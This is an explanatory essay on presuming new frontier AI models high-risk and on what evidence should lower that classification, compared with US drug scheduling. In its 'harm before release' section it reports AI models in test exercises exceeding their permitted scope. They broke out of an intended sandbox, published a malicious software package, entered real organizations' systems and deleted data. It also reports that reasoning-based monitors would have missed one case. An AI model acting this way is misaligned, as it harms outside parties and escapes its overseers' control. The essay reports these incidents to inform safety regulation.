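# Presuming new AI models high-risk, and the evidence needed to lower the classification

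## What it means to presume a new model high-risk

A presumption of high risk is a rule that puts a product in a high-risk class unless someone shows that it belongs lower. Regulators use such rules for drugs, industrial chemicals and medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act applies one to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. In early December 2026, three proposals for governing the most advanced AI models were under discussion in the US Congress. All three would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

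In a hypothetical case, a company spends $90 million training a general-purpose AI model, Model M, using 1.2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law where the company operates puts every model above 10^26 operations in a high-risk class. The company wants M out of that class because, after running its own tests, it believes that M is no more dangerous than models already on sale. One of those models, a rival that scores about as well as M, took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and so falls just under the threshold. The company's tests are encouraging but leave some doubt. Its claim is also only a comparison, so M could match the rival exactly and still be dangerous if the rival is dangerous.

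### Frontier models and the harms at issue

M is a frontier model, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. The definition is relative, so a model can be at the frontier when it comes out and well behind it a year or two later. Lawmakers single these models out partly because people know so little about them at the start. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that developers cannot readily predict such a model's capabilities before they build it, and may not know all of them afterwards.

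Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion of them. The research group Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks. It is also practical for regulators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that developers can estimate it before they build the model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check the figure. The same report advises against relying on compute alone, in part because developers now use a growing share of their computation to run models after training. Compute is also an indirect measure of risk, because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands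 in for risk. Even as a measure of capability it is imperfect, since the developer of M's rival got the same performance with a quarter less computation.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests more directly whether a model can give serious help with a severe harm or cause one itself. Evaluators might have the model attack a purpose-built computer network and measure how far it breaks in, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without its help. They can run such tests only after the model is trained, so a law that must apply before training cannot use the results as its trigger.

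M's maker also has to decide how to release it. Many companies keep a model on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The maker cannot recall those copies. *Recital 112*, an explanatory clause in the EU's AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for regulators to be told early about planned open releases, partly because the measures needed for compliance may be harder to put in place afterwards. If M is on the company's servers, a regulator who lowers its class by mistake can reverse the decision. If M's weights are public, the reversal would come too late for copies already downloaded.

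Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, named three severe harms: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. Later texts set numerical thresholds. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing help with a weapon that is not otherwise publicly available, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading the control of its developer or user. California's statute, as published by the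 legal database Counsel Stack, uses nearly the same figures.

Some items on this list are no longer speculative. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Those incidents fell far short of 50 deaths, but they are the kind of conduct the definitions describe. The definitions don't cover discrimination, surveillance or misuse of personal data. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that other laws deal with these harms, and that those laws apply based on how people use a system. A regulator could therefore be right to place M in the lowest class even though M could still do plenty of ordinary harm.

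### The five parts

Any regime that presumes high risk has five parts, and a legislature can set each of them separately.

- The trigger is the fact that brings a product under the presumption. For M it is 10^26 FLOP of training compute.
- The duties are what the maker must do for as long as its product is in the high-risk class.
- The burden of proof settles who must supply the evidence, and who loses if it is inconclusive.
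- The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to change the classification.
- The route down is the procedure for getting a downgrade, meaning a decision that moves a product to a lower-risk class or out of the regime.

Two versions of one bill show how much the trigger matters. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would not have covered M, which cost $90 million. The draft that the state senate passed that May had no cost floor, and it also covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform like a 10^26 model of 2024. That draft would have covered M and very likely its rival. A legislature could also use unfamiliarity as the trigger. *Legal Considerations* compares this to US chemicals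 law, which treats a substance as new if it is missing from the government's inventory. M would then be covered until regulators were familiar with it, though somebody would have to decide when they knew enough.

The effect of a high-risk label depends on the duties attached to it. The label may bring only testing, reporting and security duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes state laws that require companies to adopt safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. California requires a large developer to publish how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reduces that risk. Its strictest rules apply only to developers with $500 million or more in revenue. Under duties like these, M's maker writes the required documents and sells M on schedule. Under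 the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, government evaluators working inside the company would test M before the company deployed it, even internally, and the commerce secretary could block the release. A compute threshold might put M in the same class under either set of rules, but a downgrade is worth far more to the company under the House draft, so the company will fight harder for one.

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it is for M, the classification depends on who bears the burden of proof. With the same test results, M stays in the high-risk class if the company bears the burden and leaves it if the regulator does. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers must carry the responsibility and should meet it with safety cases, an idea it borrows from other industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by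 evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the version that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes, the developer identifies hazards, models how each could lead to harm, and evaluates its own precautions against limits that the regulator has set.

Requiring a developer to supply evidence is separate from ruling against it when the evidence falls short, and some proposals cover only the first. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the secretary had that power, M's maker would have to hand over its tests on request, but the rest of the bill would determine whether any doubt in them counted against M.

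Suppose next that the company does bear the burden, and that its tests leave the regulator about 80% confident that M is no more dangerous than the rival. If the standard is "more likely than not", the regulator lowers M's classification. If it is near-certainty, say 95%, M stays high-risk, with the duties that brings, unless the company finds better evidence. The wording of the standard matters too. Schuett and colleagues distinguish principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a requirement to evaluate a model under a named protocol. Under a rule, M's maker would know in advance which tests M had to pass, while under a principle an official would weigh everything the company sent in, including the quality of its tests. Schuett and colleagues think that rules give more certainty but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. For frontier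 AI, they would start mostly with principles under close oversight and add rules over time. That is sensible for a young field, but M's maker would find it hard to know beforehand what evidence would be enough.

The route down, which is the easiest part to overlook, covers who may apply and when, who decides, how long they have, and the product's status in the meantime. If M will be commercially useful for about a year and a decision takes nine months, a successful application gives the company three months of relief. Some laws have no route down and are better described as fixed classifications than as presumptions. California's definition of a frontier model is based on training compute, so M would remain a frontier model whatever its maker proved about its capabilities. By contrast, the EU lets a developer try to rebut its compute presumption, as Maldonado points out.

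### Bans, approval and notification

Public argument about AI often runs a presumption together with three other kinds of rule.

| Rule | What happens to Model M | What the company's evidence can change |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | The company informs the regulator and may sell M | Nothing, since M has no class to leave |
| Presumption of high risk | M carries the duties of the high class, on or off the market | M's class |
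| Approval before sale | M stays off the market until the regulator agrees | Whether the company may sell M |
| Ban | M stays off the market | Nothing, unless it shows that M falls outside the ban |

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled in September 2026 is a ban in this sense. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A developer could argue that its system was not superintelligent, but could not earn an exemption by showing that it was safe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is an example of approval before sale. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs permission before each release.

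The rules can also overlap, because the duties of the high-risk class may include getting approval. M would then be off the market by default, and a downgrade would free it from both the approval process and the paperwork. People tend to fear or hope for this combination when they hear "presumed high-risk", but a presumption doesn't require it.

A scheme can also work differently in practice than on paper. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process to release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The order that President Trump signed in June was much milder, setting up voluntary federal vetting for up to a month before release, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order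 that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Yet by October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system whose framework the government had not published. M's maker would therefore have had trouble finding out whether the scheme covered M.

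### Three ways to assign the burden

Across drugs, chemicals, devices and AI, lawmakers have three basic arrangements to choose from:

- The regulator must prove danger: M stays in the lower class, or on the market, until the agency shows that it is dangerous.
- The maker must prove safety: M stays in the high class, or off the market, until the company shows that it is safe enough.
- The regulator must make a finding either way: the agency has to examine M and issue a decision, whoever supplied the evidence.

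Proposals can split the burden of proof between the developer and the regulator. Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, which puts the burden on the developer. The bill would hold models to standards set by the government. But it could block a release only if the commerce secretary judged the model unacceptably dangerous, which puts the burden of that decision on the regulator.

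With M's inconclusive tests, the first two arrangements give predictable answers: M is unrestricted if the regulator must prove danger and restricted if the company must prove safety. The outcome is harder to predict if the agency must make a finding, because it may have no good basis for one. The law then needs to specify what happens when there is not enough information, or when a deadline passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework with such a deadline. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past its time limit. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as binding as the center's capacity allowed. If the center had 45 days and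 needed 60, M would go on sale with its evaluation unfinished, much as if the regulator had been required to prove danger and failed. If M had to wait for the center to finish, the company would bear the 15-day delay instead.

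## Arguments for and against the presumption

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof usually give four reasons: some harms are irreversible, developers know more about their models than regulators do, developers profit from release, and a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Critics have a serious answer to each.

### Irreversible harm

In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the 234 gallons that remained, but more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring makers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Certified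 Safe* (Salvador, 2024) opens its proposal for approving AI models with this case. Regulators could not recall an open-weight model after its release.

Delaying a model can also do irreversible harm. If the model would have helped doctors catch a disease earlier, some patients will die because a regulator held it back, and nobody will know which ones. Holding back a model that finds software flaws keeps it from attackers, but also from defenders who could use it to patch those flaws first. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that attackers already exploit insecure code and outdated systems without advanced AI, and that governments should fix those systems instead of holding back models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if dangerous capabilities spread, protecting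 critical infrastructure will probably require wide use of frontier models.

Regulators can partly answer this objection by giving selected defenders early access. Helen Toner, a policy researcher quoted by Encode AI, thought the US cybersecurity agency should have had early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, so it could coordinate defenses. Toner suggested that regulators advise before release rather than hold a veto. Early access for defenders doesn't help the doctors, though, so a presumption still has a real drawback.

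### What developers and regulators know

A developer trains the model, runs the tests and keeps the records, while outsiders see mostly what it chooses to publish. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes developers' practices as highly opaque, which leaves the checking of safety claims largely to the companies or to evaluators who test the finished product under contract. A regulator that has to prove danger therefore depends on information from the party with the least reason to supply it. Under the presumption, the developer has to prove safety, so its model stays in the high-risk class if it withholds the evidence.

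One objection is that regulators may lack the skill to judge the evidence they receive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has an operating budget of $15 million, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the Trump administration's AI plan. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who supports regulation, grants in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well.

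A regulator's lack of expertise is a worse problem when the regulator has the burden of proof, because an agency that cannot assess a developer's evidence can hardly assemble its own proof of danger. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) argues that tests can easily miss problems and that governments may not build up expertise fast enough, so developers should have to show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Presuming high risk also causes more false alarms, because an agency that cannot follow the evidence will tend to leave safe models classified as high-risk.

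### Profit from release

A developer collects the revenue from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the harm if the release goes wrong. A company that tests for an extra three months may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. These incentives are a reason to discount evidence that a developer has produced or paid for. Lorica points to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many risky mortgage-backed securities. Lorica would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

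Profit also affects what a company looks for. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A presumption avoids this because the model starts in the high-risk class and stays there if the company doesn't investigate. But it also gives the company a reason to run the tests the model is most likely to pass.

Castro answers that a national rule restrains only some of the companies with this motive. Other countries will keep producing frontier models, people will be able to download open-weight models released abroad, and US firms will bear costs that their competitors avoid. If anyone can already download a model as capable as M, keeping M in the high class does little to stop misuse. This argument is weaker the further downloadable models lag behind. It also applies only to misuse by outsiders, because keeping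 control of M inside its maker's own laboratory is just as important whatever models are available abroad.

### Harm before release

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises that the company regularly runs before release. In each exercise the model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products, which is standard for such tests.

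Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

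Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test whether that belief explained its behavior, Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it was given. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Duties that begin at release can begin too late, as the incidents show. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, so the incidents support rules on containment and monitoring more directly than rules on sales. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, finds security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned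 task or tried to evade oversight, and it thinks such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. A presumption has the drawback that M's maker would have to run this kind of test to get M out of the high class, so the containment duties have to stay in force until the tests are over.

The same report also supports the critics' claim that nobody can prove a model safe. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world. Salvador,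 who favors approval, likewise says the main challenges include writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each one.

If a law required literal proof of safety, no model would leave the high-risk class. Serious proposals set a lower standard. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) would have developers show that their activities keep risk below a level the regulator has set. This standard leaves open what the level should be.

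### How much doubt to accept

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm that the high class prevents if it is, and *K* the cost of the high class if it is not. A regulator who downgrades the model accepts an expected loss of *p* × *H*. One who keeps it in the high class accepts an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *K*. Downgrading is the better choice when *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*K*, which rearranges to:

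*p* < *K* / (*K* + *H*)

Suppose *K* is 1 and *H* is 999, which could represent $10 million of testing and delay against roughly $10 billion of harm. The limit is then 1/1000, or 0.1%, so a regulator who was 95% sure the model was safe should still keep it in the high class.

Suppose also that 5% of models like M are dangerous, and that the evaluators' test catches 90% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. Using 100,000 models makes the arithmetic easiest to follow.

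| Models that remain | Dangerous | Safe | Probability that one is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| After passing one test | 500 | 90,250 | 0.55% |
| After passing two independent tests | 50 | about 85,740 | 0.06% |

Passing one test cuts the probability by a factor of nine but leaves it at more than five times the limit. Passing two brings it under the limit, but if both are required, nearly one safe model in ten fails at least one test and so stays in the high-risk class.

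The last row assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently, so that the second one catches 90% of the dangerous models that passed the first. If both tests miss the same 500 dangerous models, the second removes about 4,500 safe models and no dangerous ones, and the probability rises slightly, to 0.58%. Even if neither test can detect just one dangerous model in a hundred, the probability after two passes is 0.106%, just over the limit, assuming each still catches 90% of dangerous models overall and their other mistakes are independent.

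Similar tests can share a blind spot. When Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents, it found that those relying on a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A second monitor reading the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake. The company's live blocking monitors did catch the behavior reliably. A regulator should therefore give more credit for a different kind of test than for another run of a similar one.

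People also disagree about the inputs. The next table keeps the same test and changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Limit | After one pass | After two | After three | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 999, prior 5% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.06% | 0.006% | 2 |
| *H* = 99, prior 5% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.06% | 0.006% | 1 |
| *H* = 9,999, prior 5% | 0.01% | 0.55% | 0.06% | 0.006% | 3 |
| *H* = 999, prior 1% | 0.1% | 0.106% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 2 |
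| *H* = 999, prior 20% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.28% | 0.03% | 3 |

The prior is the probability before any testing. If it were 0.05%, the model would already be under the 0.1% limit, and a regulator would have no good reason to classify it as high-risk. So the rule affects whether to presume a new model high-risk, as well as when to lift that presumption.

Much of the public argument is about these inputs. Castro's point about foreign models implies that *H* is small, because *H* counts only the harm that the high class prevents. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory vetting would add little security and would damage a sector that supports much of the economy's growth, which implies a low *H* and a high *K*. Lorica thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low, which implies a low prior. Neither they nor their opponents give figures that would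 settle the matter. The 90% catch rate is also an assumption, since evaluators have too few confirmed dangerous models to measure it.

The rule still helps with particular decisions. If M's maker plans to publish the weights, *H* is larger than if M stays on the company's servers, because nobody can reverse a mistaken downgrade once the weights are public. The same two test results could therefore justify lowering M's class for hosted use but not for open release.

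### The precautionary principle

The decision rule needs a value for *p*, and there may be no good one for a new technology. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), give this as one reason why approval regulation, applied simplistically, fits frontier AI badly. They also say the product is hard to define, since many parties may modify a model after its developer finishes it. They don't rule out approval, and think better testing and experience with other kinds of AI rules could improve the fit.

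One response to unknown probabilities is the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and environmental advocates issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A presumption of high risk is close to the Wingspread version, but adds a way to lower the classification with evidence.

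In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, would forbid every option, including regulation. Keeping a medicine off the market, for example, also puts lives at risk. He argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In the decision rule, the strong form sets *K* to zero, which makes the limit zero as well, so no evidence can ever justify a downgrade.

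Sunstein does allow precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators pay attention to the costs. That exception fits the harms at issue here better than it fits most environmental disputes. It still requires a regulator to consider the worst outcome of holding a model back, such as a large cyberattack that defenders could have used the model to prevent.

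### Approval before release, and its rivals

Salvador's scheme is the most detailed of the proposals for approval before release. It covers any model that a firm plans to train with compute above a high threshold. Before training, the firm applies for authorization with details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will develop, and evidence that the agreed security measures are in place. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the firm plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. If the finished model passes, the regulator issues a document setting out the permitted uses and the safety measures that must continue after release.

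The template for the presumption is the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new types of aircraft. Salvador notes that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. (A midair collision near Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people.) Certification is only one reason for the 2010–2024 record, and aviation is a mature technology whose failures engineers understand well. According to Castro, the agency's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, longer than most AI models stay in use. Salvador acknowledges that overhead is a problem and that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally.

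Amodei proposed something similar in June 2026, with less involvement before training. Qualified third parties would test models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. M's maker would be exempt if it fell below both financial thresholds. Amodei explains that Anthropic favored transparency rules instead in 2023 and 2024 because the risks were too unclear for lawmakers to target. He now thinks they are clear enough, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's own models.

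A much weaker draft bill, which Anthropic circulated in October, would have let the government prohibit a model only if there was an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. After similar complaints from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

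If a court read "imminent" as at least more likely than not, the government could act only when *p* was above 50%. Under the decision rule, that threshold makes sense only if blocking a safe model does as much harm as releasing a dangerous one. The two harms might be close if the blocked model were a company's flagship product and the dangerous one would cause $1 billion in damage, but not if the damage were many times larger.

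Other proposals from 2026 differ mainly in what the government could do with an unfavorable result:

- OpenAI's blueprint, which it published in June, is the framework with a testing deadline and no power to block that the Institute for Security and Technology examined.
- Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been drafting a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
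- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for government hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Of these proposals it comes closest to a system of classes in which a model could move up or down.
- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated December 4, would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed a covered system and would ban the most dangerous systems outright.

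Some opponents of approval also want to change the current US approach. Castro would increase CAISI's funding and rely on agreements under which developers give it access for testing. The libertarian Cato Institute calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but also criticizes the current approach as seemingly arbitrary, because the industry has no public standard for what makes a model safe or dangerous. It cites a 2026 episode in which the government applied export controls to Anthropic's models without warning and the company saw no way to comply except to shut them down. Under a presumption with published criteria, a company would at least know how its model was classified and how to change that.

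Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate firms instead of models. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets, sabotage by employees, or many small models working together. They also think spending is easier for legislators to track than technical properties such as compute. A covered firm might have to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it found, so nobody would need to decide what counted as a new model.

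Under such a law, M's maker could not earn a downgrade by testing M, because M would have no class. The firm could leave the regime only by spending less. This removes the problem of proving a model safe, but also the reward for doing so. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule aimed at the biggest spenders would miss many of the firms that mattered. They write that strict limits on using and possessing powerful models might then become necessary, at serious risk to personal liberty.

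## Drug scheduling: how substances enter Schedule I and what gets them out

US law does not presume that every new drug is highly dangerous. A new drug starts outside all five schedules of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, of which Schedule I is the strictest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), the act covers only substances that Congress or the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has designated, individually or as a class, plus drugs that closely imitate them. In January 2025 it still did not cover kratom and *Salvia divinorum*, two plant drugs that DEA calls "drugs of concern". The act exempts alcohol and tobacco by name.

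The mistaken belief that new drugs start in Schedule I probably comes from a different statute. A company cannot sell a new medicine until FDA approves it, so new medicines are off the market by default. But an unapproved drug isn't automatically a controlled one. Schedule I is much more restrictive, because making, dispensing or possessing the drug is legal only in federally approved research, and doctors cannot prescribe it.

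US drug law contains one real presumption of high risk. Since 2018, chemicals in a family related to the painkiller fentanyl have been in Schedule I because of their molecular structure, whether or not anyone has tested them.

### The ways in

DEA normally uses formal rulemaking. It can start the process itself, or act on a request from the Department of Health and Human Services or a petition from any interested party. It must first ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, which FDA staff prepare by considering eight factors:

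1. how much potential the drug has for abuse, in itself or compared with other drugs
2. the evidence of how it acts on the body
3. how much scientists know about it in general
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they do so now
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is
6. the danger to public health
7. how readily users become dependent on it, psychologically or physically
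8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control

DEA must accept the health department's scientific and medical findings, and it may not schedule a drug if the department recommends against control. Otherwise, DEA does its own analysis, publishes a proposal, takes comments and offers a hearing. To place a drug in Schedule I, it must find that the drug has a high potential for abuse, has no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States, and lacks accepted safety for use under medical supervision. A court can reject findings not supported by substantial evidence. The government therefore bears the burden of proof for placing a drug in Schedule I.

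Rulemaking can take years, so in 1984 Congress let DEA put a drug in Schedule I temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". DEA gives 30 days' notice and considers only factors 4, 5 and 6, which concern abuse and public health. DEA needs no evidence of how the drug acts on the body. A temporary order lasts two years, plus one more if a permanent rule is pending, and the statute bars courts from reviewing it.

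The analogue rule of 1986 covers drugs that are not on any schedule. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that prosecutors must show that the drug's structure is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug, that its actual, claimed or intended effect is at least substantially similar, and that it was meant for human consumption. The law then treats it as a Schedule I drug, but only for that case, so another jury can decide differently about the same chemical.

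DEA can also issue a scheduling order without the usual findings or procedures when a drug treaty requires control. Finally, Congress can schedule a substance by passing a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) notes that Congress can do so whether or not the drug meets the criteria that bind DEA. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, and it has been there since.

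### The fentanyl family

Fentanyl, which is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, is in Schedule II because doctors use it for severe pain. In 2013 a close relative, acetyl fentanyl, appeared on the illicit market, and others followed. Between 2015 and February 1, 2018, according to DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances*, the agency used emergency orders against 17 of them, one at a time, and found at least 492 overdose deaths in the process. After each order, illicit chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version it didn't cover.

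On February 6, 2018, DEA issued an emergency order placing the whole family of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. The order lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of its rings with another ring. It covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes, unless the substance has its own listing. This includes molecules that no one has ever made. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* estimates that the family has about 4,800 possible members, of which federal agencies had encountered about 44.

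The trigger here is chemical structure, which has much the same appeal as training compute does for AI models. A laboratory can identify a molecule's structure without knowing what the drug does to people. DEA relied on the fact that similar molecules tend to have similar effects, but there are exceptions. In 1985 the agency temporarily scheduled two relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, partly because of their structure. It released both in 1986, after further study found no evidence of abuse potential. Naloxone is structurally similar to the opioid oxycodone but reverses opioid overdoses.

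Federal officials disagreed about whether chemical structure alone should be enough to place a fentanyl-related substance in Schedule I. Health officials told GAO that the definition should also require opioid-like activity, so that fewer harmless substances would have to be removed from the schedule later. DEA officials replied that nobody would then know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested it. Congress had used both structure and activity to define a class of synthetic cannabinoids it banned in 2012, but the fentanyl definition uses structure alone, as DEA preferred.

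But an emergency order expires, so in February 2020 DEA asked the health department for the eight-factor evaluation it needed to make the listing permanent. In *The Overdose Crisis*, testimony to Congress on behalf of FDA, Throckmorton (2021) reported that FDA could not produce one because the class was too large, data existed on fewer than 30 members, and some of those studied lacked the opioid activity that the listing assumed. Throckmorton nonetheless supported a law that would put the class in Schedule I on the "presumption" that its members would act like fentanyl.

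Under ordinary rulemaking, fentanyl-related substances could not have been permanently listed as a class without the missing evidence. Instead, Congress extended the emergency order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). In July 2025, Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) permanently placed the class in Schedule I. The act lets the attorney general publish a list of substances in the class, but a substance that fits the definition is controlled even if the list omits it.

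By March 2021 the health department had evaluated 15 members of the class individually and recommended Schedule I for all of them. DEA then gave at least 30 members their own permanent entries, with rules covering ten in April 2021, four in May 2021, nine in December 2023, and seven in September 2025 (Federal Register). Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* reported that DEA had proposed entries for three more in June 2025.

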